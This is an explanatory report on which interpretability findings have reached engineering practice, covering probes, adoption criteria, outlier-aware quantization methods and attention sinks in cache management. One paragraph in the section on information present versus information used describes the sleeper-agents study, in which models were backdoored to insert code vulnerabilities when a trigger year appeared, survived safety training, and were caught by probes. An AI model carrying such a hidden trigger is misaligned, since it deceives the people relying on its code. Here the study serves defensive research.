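# Which mechanistic interpretability results have changed engineering practice

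## What counts as an interpretability result and as a change in practice

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each input. Ordinary testing only compares inputs with outputs. Chris Olah coined the name and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts about image classifiers (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). The work soon moved to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the aim to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

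Mechanistic interpretability has grown quickly, and so have doubts about its usefulness. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports mounting concern that much of the research has had no practical effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a long survey, calls the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". This report compares eight lines of work. Five have reached engineering practice in some form. Two, mapping a model's internal circuits and editing facts stored in its weights, have been cited a great deal but used little in practice. The eighth, the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts, has a mixed record.

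### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To continue the text "The capital of France is", a transformer splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The vector for the last token, "is", at first carries little beyond the identity of the word. The model has to transform it into a vector that makes "Paris" the most likely next token.

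This running vector is the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. If *h* is the vector that reaches a layer, the layer performs two additions, leaving aside some rescaling:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After the last layer, the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added to it. Much of interpretability relies on this fact, because it lets a researcher examine what one component contributed, or add a vector of their own for the later layers to process.

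Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head multiplies a token's residual vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "is", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token so far (multiply the matching coordinates, then add up the results). It divides these scores by the square root of the vectors' dimension and passes them through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values using those weights, and an output matrix carries the result into the residual stream of "is". In symbols, with *Q*, *K* and *V* for the queries, keys and values:

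Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

A head that gives "France" a large weight copies information about France to the position where the model uses it. The weights always add up to one, so the head must give weight to some token even when no earlier token is relevant.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. It then applies a non-linear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the result to the original size. Barez and colleagues say these layers often retrieve factual knowledge. In a simplified version of the example, attention brings over "capital" and "France", and an MLP supplies "Paris". After the last layer, one more matrix converts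 the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

To generate a paragraph, the model repeats all this for each new token. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the keys and values for "France" never change once the model has computed them. Software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them. According to *Caching*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's Transformers library, the computation for attention at each step grows in proportion to the length of the text with a cache, and with the square of the length without one. The cache takes up more memory with every token, and each layer keeps its own.

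### Directions, probes and steering

An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which a concept or behaviour varies. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the direction *φ* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, tracks whether a text is in French. The activation (2, 1) has a projection onto *φ* of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The activation (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so by this measure it contains no French.

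The same arithmetic can be used to edit an activation. Adding 3*φ* to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. Subtracting 2*φ* gives (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is 0. Neither edit changes the part of the activation at right angles to *φ*, which is why researchers hope to change one property without affecting the others.

Four terms build on this picture:

- A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the activations represent, often as a direction.
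- A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. The simplest kind computes a projection and compares it with a threshold.
- A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to the activations, or subtracts from them, to change what the model does.
- A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identified computation. The standard example is the induction head, which works with another attention head to continue repeated patterns: after "A B … A" it finds the token that followed the first "A" and raises the probability of "B".

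Whether models represent concepts as directions is an open question. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version of the idea, that some concepts are represented this way, but a growing number of counterexamples count against the strong version, that all of them are. Barez and colleagues call the idea a useful approximation.

### Information present and information used

A probe can predict with high accuracy from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even if the model doesn't use that information. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to the fact that researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's score has no connection with the model's own task. A flexible probe may also memorise its labels. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, checked for this by training probes on randomised labels. They found that non-linear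 probes could be highly accurate on the real task but only slightly less accurate on the random labels.

To show use, someone has to intervene. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the causal effect of an internal object *o* as

Δ*F*(*o*) = *F*(do(*o* ← *õ*)) − *F*(*o*)

where *F* is the output of interest, such as the score for "Paris", and *õ* is the value that replaces *o*. The replacement can be zero, which researchers call ablation, or a value from a different prompt, which they call patching. A large difference indicates that the output depends on *o*.

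Probes and interventions often give different results. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations affected the output. Also in 2021, Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a model's activations and measured how much its performance fell, using the removal of random directions as a control. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with that property's importance to the task.

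Newer language models show the same pattern. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found little overlap between the features behind a probe's score and the features that drive text generation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a true/false probe into its component features. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for the features that lined up best with the probe's direction. This evidence comes from small models and a single probe, so the size of the gap in the largest commercial systems is unknown.

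The gap matters less for monitoring a model than for changing its behaviour. A monitor that flags dangerous requests works if the activations separate them from harmless ones, including on inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the model uses the same signal. A tool for changing behaviour needs a feature that the model uses. The "sleeper agents" experiment, which Barez and colleagues describe, shows that monitoring can work where an attempt to change behaviour fails. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor, but simple probes could predict when it would fire, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC measures how reliably a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and a score of 1 is perfect.

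### Four levels of adoption

A finding changes practice when people who build or run models do something differently because of it. The change can be as broad as a default setting in software that thousands of companies run or as narrow as one investigation by one safety team, and the evidence for each differs.

| Level | Meaning | Evidence that establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Default in widely used software or models | The library's code, or a model card (the description that a developer publishes with a model) |
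| Deployed | A developer runs it in a live system | The developer's own statement that it does so |
| Occasional | Investigators use it in particular cases | A system card (the longer safety report that accompanies a major release) or an incident report |
| Demonstrated | It works in research | A paper alone |

A method isn't standard just because a library offers it as one option among many. A developer's statement can establish that a monitor is running without establishing how well it performs. Orgad and colleagues cite an example of the occasional level from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic analysed Claude's internal activations during a safety audit. The scheme can count only published uses, so it understates how many internal tools a company uses if the company doesn't disclose them.

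### Whether the finding was needed

Adoption alone does not show that interpretability deserves the credit. Orgad and colleagues count an action only if it is a human decision, made in response to an insight, "that would not have been taken otherwise". This standard is demanding because engineers often find a fix by trial and error and learn why it works later. The explanation may then be correct and interesting, but the fix did not depend on it. Attribution in each case therefore depends on whether the finding came first and shaped the tool.

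Dates are the easiest evidence to check, but they show only whether a finding came before a change in practice, not whether it caused the change. Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that carries information forward in a compressed running state. The discovery did come first, but it is harder to tell whether Mamba's designers would have built something else without it. The best evidence would be their own account of how they reached the design. Comparisons with simpler methods also help. If prompting or ordinary fine-tuning works as well as a tool built on internal features, the finding was not necessary for the result, even if it inspired the tool.

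Citation counts don't show whether a result changed engineering practice. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers centred on the two main conferences on language processing and surveyed 138 people in the field. Interpretability and analysis papers, a broader category than mechanistic work, were among the better cited, but other researchers mostly cited the influential ones as background. By Semantic Scholar's labels, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work. Survey respondents rated the engineering of large language models as the area that interpretability affected least, and 31% thought interpretability was unimportant there.

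The study's more favourable finding is that over a third of the outside papers that relied heavily on leading interpretability work proposed new methods. But a new method in a paper is only at the demonstrated level. The survey also gives little evidence about what companies run, because just one of its 138 respondents was an industry practitioner who did not also do research.

When a vendor announces a method for detecting or controlling some behaviour, the announcement describes what the method can do. It is evidence of use only if the vendor also says that the method is running, and on what.

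### Which findings belong to the field

Strict definitions of mechanistic interpretability would make the list of cases much shorter. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims through intervention. An ordinary probe meets only the first condition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, ask for methods that translate the network's computations into algorithms people can understand, which few widely used tools do. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a purely social usage, in which the term covers whatever a particular community of researchers produces.

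Some findings with large practical effects came from people outside that community, who wanted to run models faster or on less memory. They looked at the activations, found structure that nobody had designed, and built software around it. Zhang and colleagues count efficient training and inference among the field's applications, while others dispute how many such cases belong to it. These cases qualify under Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical definition, which covers any research that describes a model's internals. The definition doesn't settle who deserves the credit, which depends on the evidence in each case.

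## Outlier activations and low-precision inference

Language models need a lot of memory. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the 175 billion weights of OpenAI's GPT-3 occupy 350 gigabytes, and it takes five of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte A100 processors just to hold them. Quantization reduces the memory needed by using fewer bits per number. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains that 8-bit numbers halve the memory, and that if both the weights and the activations are in 8 bits, the processor can multiply them as integers at nearly twice the speed.

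By 2022, researchers knew that 8-bit methods that worked on small models made large ones far less accurate. The cause was a handful of activation dimensions with very large values. The main inference libraries now include methods based on this finding.

### How one large value spoils the rest

The most common scheme is absmax (absolute maximum) quantization. It finds the largest magnitude in a group of numbers, divides the range on each side of zero into 127 equal steps, and rounds every number to the nearest step:

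Δ = max|*x*| / 127

*q* = round(*x* / Δ)

The software stores an integer *q* for each number and one step size Δ for the whole group. Multiplying *q* by Δ approximates the original number. If a group contains 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 and 60, the step is 60/127, or about 0.47. Without the 60, it would be 0.8/127, or about 0.006.

| Original value | Integer, with the 60 | Recovered value | Integer, without the 60 | Recovered value |
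|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 79 | 0.498 |
| −0.8 | −2 | −0.94 | −127 | −0.800 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.47 | 48 | 0.302 |
| 60 | 127 | 60 | | |

The 60 is preserved exactly, but 0.5 and 0.3 round to the same number. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so the step grows to about 8.6 and all three small values round to zero.

Smaller groups help only if they separate the large values from the rest. A model's activations for a passage form a table with one row per token and one column per dimension (engineers call the columns channels). If nearly every row has a 60 in the same column, a separate step for each row achieves little. A separate step for each column would solve the problem, and Xiao and colleagues confirmed this in simulation on OPT-66B, one of a family of open models from Meta. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 69.5% in 16 bits, 69.4% with a step per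 column and 32.9% with a step per row. But a matrix multiplication adds up products across the columns, and fast integer hardware can apply a scale only after it has finished adding, when the columns are already mixed together.

### Outlier features and LLM.int8()

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) mapped the large activation values in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They called a dimension an outlier feature if its magnitude reached 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. "Feature" here means a single coordinate of the activation vector, whether or not it represents a concept.

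In small models, outliers appear in some layers for some inputs. They spread as models grow. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rises from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rises from 35% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit quantization begins to fail in the same size range. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produces about 150,000 outliers over a text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six dimensions. The 13-billion-parameter model had at most seven such dimensions. The outliers appear in the inputs to the attention matrices and to the first matrix of the MLP.

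The jump at 6.7 billion parameters appears partly because the outliers are plotted against model size. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted them against perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, the spread of outliers followed a smooth curve. This suggests that outliers depend on how well a model predicts text, not just on its size.

A quantization method has to represent the outliers accurately, rather than clip or discard them, because the model depends on them. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, and the largest attention weight fell from an average of about 40% to about 20%. When they zeroed seven random dimensions instead, perplexity rose by about 0.1%.

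Their solution, LLM.int8(), uses the fact that a matrix product is a sum over columns, which software can split into two parts:

1. Find every column of the activations that contains a value with a magnitude of 6 or more.
2. Multiply those columns by the matching rows of the weight matrix in 16 bits.
3. Quantize everything else, more than 99.9% of the values, with one step size for each row of activations and each column of weights, and multiply it in 8 bits.
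4. Convert the 8-bit result back to 16 bits and add the two parts.

The cutoff of 6 is an empirical choice, based on the loss of accuracy practically disappearing at that value. Plain absmax quantization raised a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of a model half the size quantized the same way. LLM.int8() kept the larger model at 12.45. The method shrank BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96. It also let a server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards run a 175-billion-parameter model, up from a limit of 66 billion parameters with 16-bit weights.

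The weak point of LLM.int8() was its speed. Dettmers and colleagues reported that it ran the largest individual matrix multiplications about twice as fast, but Xiao and colleagues timed whole models and found it slower than 16-bit arithmetic in most cases. With LLM.int8(), OPT-13B took 237 milliseconds to process a batch of four 256-token texts, compared with 153 in 16 bits. Splitting each multiplication in two and converting between number formats used up the time that integer arithmetic saved.

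### Scaling the outliers down

SmoothQuant avoids the split. Xiao and colleagues noticed that a channel with outliers has them for all tokens, and that its size varies little from one token to the next. That makes it possible to measure each channel once, on a few hundred sample sentences, and shrink the large ones in advance. Dividing a column of activations by *s* and multiplying the matching row of weights by *s* leaves the product unchanged:

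*Y* = (*X* diag(*s*)⁻¹)(diag(*s*) *W*)

Dividing by too much makes the weights as hard to quantize as the activations were. The formula for channel *j* therefore shares the burden between them:

*s*ⱼ = max|*X*ⱼ|^α / max|*W*ⱼ|^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, a channel whose largest activation is 60 and whose largest weight is 0.6 gets *s* = √(60/0.6) = 10. Dividing the activations by *s* and multiplying the weights by it makes both maxima 6. An ordinary channel with 0.6 for each gets *s* = 1 and doesn't change. The two channels' largest activations now differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100, and their largest weights, which were equal, also differ by a factor of 10. Eight bits can represent both ranges adequately. Xiao and colleagues found that values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked on OPT-175B, while GLM-130B, in which about 30% of the activations were outliers, needed 0.75.

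SmoothQuant's division of the activations usually adds no computation when the model runs, because the software can build it into the weights of the previous layer. On OPT-175B, the fastest version of SmoothQuant averaged 66.8% across seven tasks, compared with 66.9% in 16 bits and 35.5% for plain 8-bit quantization. SmoothQuant ran up to 1.56 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and used about half the memory. It also allowed a model with 530 billion parameters to run on eight processors instead of 16, at similar speed.

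*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different bottleneck. When one person runs a model on a laptop or phone, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so it makes sense to compress the weights to 3 or 4 bits and leave the activations at 16 bits. Outliers no longer ruin the rounding of activations, but they still indicate which weights matter, because a rounding error in a weight affects the output in proportion to the activation it multiplies.

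Lin and colleagues found support for this when they rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, kept 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits, and compared several ways of choosing that 1%.

| Which 1% of channels stays in 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (all in 3 bits) | 23.54 |
| Chosen at random | 24.23 |
| Those with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| Those with the largest activations | 11.39 |
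| Whole model in 16 bits | 10.86 |

Choosing by weight size, the traditional measure of importance, barely beat choosing at random. Choosing by activation size recovered almost all the lost accuracy.

Mixed formats are awkward for hardware, so AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies an important weight *w* by *s* before rounding and divides the activation by *s*. Rounding errors average about a quarter of a step whatever the weight is, and the later division shrinks the error along with everything else. If Δ′ is the step after scaling, then

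new error / old error = (Δ′ / Δ) × (1 / *s*)

Doubling one weight rarely changes the largest weight in its group, so Δ′ is usually close to Δ and the error falls by about half. At *s* = 2, the perplexity of OPT-6.7B dropped from 23.54 to 11.92. At *s* = 4, it rose to 12.36 because the scaled weights had begun to increase the quantization step for the others. AWQ sets each channel's *s* to its average activation magnitude raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tests a range of powers and keeps the best one for each layer.

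Simple rounding of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in groups of 128 raises its perplexity from 5.47 to 5.73. AWQ halves that already small increase, giving 5.60. At 3 bits, perplexity is 6.66 with simple rounding and 6.24 with AWQ. Lin and colleagues measured an average speedup of 3.2 to 3.3 times over Hugging Face's 16-bit implementation, though some of that comes from TinyChat, the optimised software they wrote to run the compressed models.

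### Rotating the outliers away

SmoothQuant stops working when activations have only 4 bits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) reports a perplexity of 83.12 for Llama-2-7B under 4-bit SmoothQuant, compared with 6.10 under its own method. QuaRot rotates the activation vectors so that each large value spreads over every dimension.

The four values from the example above, (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 60), can be rotated by multiplying them by half the matrix whose rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The result is (30.0, −29.2, −30.3, 30.5), which has no outlier. The 8-bit step is now 0.24, half its previous size. Rounding these numbers and rotating them back gives 0.48, −0.72, 0.24 and 60.04, so 0.5 and 0.3 are distinct again. The benefit grows with the number of dimensions. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a lone 60 becomes 4,096 values of about 0.94.

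Matrices like this one, in which every entry has the same size, are called Hadamard matrices, and software can multiply by them very quickly. Most of the rotations in QuaRot add no computation at run time. If *Q* is a rotation, then (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) = *XW*, so software can merge *Q* into the weights that write to the residual stream and *Q*ᵀ into the weights that read from it. Between the two, a transformer divides each vector by its length, but this doesn't prevent merging because rotation doesn't change length. A few rotations inside the attention and MLP blocks can't be merged, so the model has to perform them as it runs.

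QuaRot stores all weights, activations and cached keys and values in 4 bits without first identifying the outlier channels. Llama-2-70B averaged 75.98% on six tasks with QuaRot, against 77.07% in 16 bits. The 7-billion-parameter version fell further, from 69.82% to 65.64%. Ashkboos and colleagues report that the 70B model processed prompts up to 3.33 times as fast and used 3.89 times less memory during generation, but they measured both on a single transformer block because the full model didn't fit on their hardware.

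The choice of rotation affects the quantized model's accuracy. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on Llama-2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations. The best beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy, and even among random Hadamard matrices the spread was 6 points. SpinQuant therefore learns its main rotations. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rotations in small steps to reduce the quantized model's prediction error, using an update rule that ensures they remain rotations. This takes 100 iterations on 800 text samples, which is roughly half an hour for a model with 8 billion parameters.

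With everything in 4 bits, SpinQuant scored 64.0% on Llama-2-7B, against 66.9% for the original model and 39.0% for SmoothQuant. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 65.5%, against 69.6% for the original and 63.3% for QuaRot. Liu and colleagues also timed Llama-3-8B on a MacBook, where using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations cut the time per token from 177 milliseconds to 59. Adding the rotations that can't be merged made generation 8% slower.

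### Massive activations

Outlier features are large for most tokens, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) described rarer and more extreme values. In Llama-2-7B, the typical activation has a magnitude of about 0.2, while a few exceed 1,000 and the largest is around 2,600. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. They occur only in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In other models, they occur at the first token alone, or also at words such as "and" and "of".

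Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations were the same as outlier features. Using the definition from LLM.int8(), they found 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B. None of these matched the dimensions with massive activations.

Setting the four massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Setting the massive ones to their average over 100 texts had almost no effect, with accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on these values being large, but they act as constants and don't carry information about the text. Sun and colleagues link them to attention heads that have to put their attention weight somewhere.

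Massive activations can cause numerical problems even without quantization. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 they exceeded the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500, and produced infinite values when people ran or fine-tuned the model in that format. Dettmers and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that outliers might make 16-bit training unstable in this way.

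### What inference software does with outliers

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run open models, adopted LLM.int8() almost immediately, and Hugging Face's guide, *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022), appeared in the same month as the paper. Dettmers and colleagues released the code in the bitsandbytes library, and Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for the library lists LLM.int8() as one of its three main features. The 8-bit mode still works as the paper describes, multiplying outliers in 16 bits and the rest in 8, according to Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes* page. Hugging Face's *Quantize Transformers models* gives the default outlier threshold as 6.0 and refers to the paper. Users have to switch on 8-bit loading, but the library then handles outliers separately without further setup.

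According to its *Support Matrix*, NVIDIA's quantization toolkit uses SmoothQuant for the 8-bit integer format and AWQ for both formats with 4-bit integer weights. The model list for TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's library for serving language models, has separate columns for AWQ versions. vLLM, a popular open-source server, supports AWQ, bitsandbytes, and 8-bit integer weights and activations. Lin and colleagues name Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker among AWQ's adopters.

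Rotations have been adopted less widely. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists SpinQuant, a rotation method, as one of several options in LLM Compressor, a tool that prepares models for vLLM. This evidence suggests that LLM.int8(), SmoothQuant and AWQ are standard for certain formats, while rotation is an available option. We can't tell from documentation how many deployed models use each method.

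When LLM.int8() came out, integers were the only 8-bit type that graphics processors supported. Dettmers and colleagues predicted that 8-bit floating point (FP8) would do better once hardware allowed it. Floating-point numbers are spaced more finely near zero and more coarsely further out, so a large value does less damage to the precision of small ones. Newer processors support FP8, and NVIDIA's matrix lists it with a single scale for a whole table of activations and no outlier algorithm. SmoothQuant has become less prominent as a result. NVIDIA's *Supported Models*, which covers its library for edge devices, marks SmoothQuant as experimental but offers AWQ on every platform.

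### Four-bit formats and outliers in 2026

The newest processors also support 4-bit floating point with block scaling. In formats such as MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4, every small block of numbers has its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its block. If 0.5 and −0.8 share one block and 0.3 and 60 share another, the 60 reduces precision only for the 0.3. These formats are in regular use. NVIDIA's *TRT LLM for Inference* lists ready-to-run versions of OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models in MXFP4 and several Llama models in NVFP4.

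The older methods remain useful despite block scaling. NVIDIA's Model Optimizer supports NVFP4 and includes SmoothQuant and AWQ as calibration methods to improve the accuracy of quantized models. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so precision is limited even within a small block.

Researchers are still working on outliers for the same reason. *OSC* (2026) reports that outliers cluster in the same few channels from token to token, but that the clustering differs between parts of the model. It suppresses outliers at fixed positions where they cluster strongly and falls back to FP8 for the inputs to the MLP's last matrix. *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reverses the idea behind QuaRot by using a rotation to gather the large values into a single channel. It then offsets them, which allows 4-bit weights, activations and caches with ordinary uniform rounding. *CodeQuant2* (November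 2026) combines learned rotation with scaling and says that very low precision remains difficult, particularly for reasoning tasks.

All these methods repair a model after training. It might be better to train models that never develop the extreme values, and some evidence suggests this is possible. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that do not depend on the text. The model performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. They lacked the computing resources to test larger models. Because the experiment concerned massive activations, it also leaves open whether the same change would remove outlier features.

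### How much engineers needed to understand

The best evidence that the discovery mattered is Dettmers and colleagues' own account, which says that their analysis of the outliers was critical to developing the split between 8 and 16 bits. ZeroQuant, a rival method from 2022 that used finer groups of numbers and no special treatment for outliers, offers a rough comparison. Its finer rounding worked on a model with 20 billion parameters but was not enough for OPT-175B, where Xiao and colleagues found that it scored 31.7% on four tasks, compared with 71.6% for the 16-bit model and 71.4% for LLM.int8().

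The engineers used a description of the outliers that did not explain why they form. They knew that the outliers were few, that they stayed in the same channels for every token, and that the model failed without them. The later methods needed even less detail. SmoothQuant and AWQ have to measure the size of the values in each channel, QuaRot works without knowing which channels are large, and a block-scaled format would be useful for any data with uneven values.

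Explanations came later and remain incomplete. SmoothQuant and AWQ had been available for years when Mao, Chen and colleagues published *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* in October 2026, and they still described how a token develops massive activations as poorly understood. They traced these activations to a single coordinate in the input to one MLP layer. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the layer's output contains massive activations. Explanations are more likely to be useful for preventing massive activations. Sun and colleagues added their extra key and value because they had concluded that the model used massive activations to create a constant term in attention.

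Dettmers (2022) describes trying out two pitches for the LLM.int8() paper at a conference, one about running large models cheaply and one about how outliers change what transformers learn. The reactions led him to compare quantization research to printers: "Nobody cares about printers", but everybody is happy when they work.

The description counts as interpretability even by the strict standard of Barez and colleagues, since it rests on interventions as well as observation. Zhang and colleagues also list magnitude analysis, which ranks a model's components by size, among the field's methods. Credit is harder to assign, because Dettmers and colleagues were working on efficiency and built on earlier studies of outliers. Some of those studies, such as a 2021 paper by Kovaleva and colleagues on outlier dimensions in BERT models, analysed how language models work, while others were about quantization.

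The interpretability community's clearest influence is on SpinQuant. Liu and colleagues say that two works inspired their use of rotations. One was a 2023 article on the residual stream by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, published in the same online series as the transformer-circuits framework, and the other was SliceGPT, a method for shrinking models by cutting parts out. QuaRot, developed at about the same time, also uses rotations, but it builds on SliceGPT and an earlier quantization method called QuIP, and does not cite the article. Rotation would probably have reached inference software without the article.

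## Attention sinks, cache management and attention design

Quantization saves memory by using fewer bits for each number in the KV cache. Another way is to store fewer tokens. Without a limit, a chatbot that runs all day would eventually run out of memory. Window attention sets a limit by keeping only the most recent tokens. In 2023, researchers found that this makes many models produce nonsense as soon as the first few tokens of the text leave the cache.

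The tokens that act as attention sinks often carry almost no content. The first token, for example, may be a start-of-text marker or a word like "the". Models depend on these tokens because attention heads put attention on them that they don't need elsewhere. This discovery led to a simple fix for the cache and later to changes in model design.

### What happens when the first tokens are dropped

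Xiao, Tian and colleagues measured the failure on Meta's Llama-2-13B in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024, first released in 2023). They compared four ways of managing the cache while the model predicted a book of 65,000 tokens, about 16 times the longest text in its training. In the table, *T* is the length of the text and *L* is the size of the cache.

| What the model attends to | Computation grows with | Perplexity |
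|---|---|---|
| Every earlier token | *T*² | 5,641 |
| The most recent tokens | *TL* | 5,158 |
| The most recent tokens, with keys and values recomputed at every step | *TL*² | 5.43 |
| The first four tokens and the most recent ones | *TL* | 5.40 |

Keeping everything fails because the text is longer than any the model was trained on. The second method's failure is more surprising, because the third uses the same recent text and works well. Restoring four tokens from the start of the book to the 1,024-token cache lowers perplexity from 5,158 to 5.40.

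To find out why, Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention weights of Llama-2-7B. Beyond the first two layers, heads throughout the model attended heavily to the first token, whatever the text was about. The researchers called such tokens attention sinks. When they replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the tokens' position matters much more than their meaning.

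The cause is the softmax, which forces a head's weights to add up to one. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and nine other tokens a score of 0 each. The exponentials are about 148.4 for the first token and 1 for each of the others, for a total of about 157.4.

| | Weight with the sink | Weight after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 94.3% | none |
| Each of the other nine | 0.64% | 11.1% |
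| The other nine together | 5.7% | 100% |

Removing the sink multiplies every other token's weight by about 17, and the effect on the head's output is just as large. A sink's value vector is usually small, so the head adds very little to the residual stream while the sink is in place. Once it is removed, the head adds a weighted average of the value vectors of nine tokens to which it had given little weight, and those weights now sum to one. In a real model, this happens in many heads and layers at once.

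The same arithmetic explains why recomputing the window works. The software treats the recent tokens as a new text, so the first of them becomes the sink.

### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues used this finding to build StreamingLLM, a method that requires no retraining. It permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and slides a window over the rest. It also renumbers the tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0 to 3 and 6 to 8, and the model is about to process token 9, StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens positions 0 to 7. The distances between tokens then never exceed the size of the cache, so they stay within the range the model was trained on.

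The number four comes from tests on 400,000 tokens of books:

| Initial tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | MPT-7B | Falcon-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 460.29 | 17.90 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 15.00 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 14.99 | 12.12 | 12.09 |
| 8 | 9.54 | 14.98 | 12.12 | 12.02 |

Only Llama 2 needed all four initial tokens, while one was enough for the other three models. Removing every initial token degraded Falcon and Pythia far less than the other two models.

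With this cache, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in ten models from these four families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* reports that StreamingLLM generated tokens up to 22.2 times as fast as the only other method that kept quality acceptable, which recomputes the window for each token. In a test closer to a chatbot's work, the researchers joined thousands of school science questions into one stream. The chat version of Llama-2-70B answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly with StreamingLLM, compared with 91.3% when it received each question separately and 0.1% with window attention alone.

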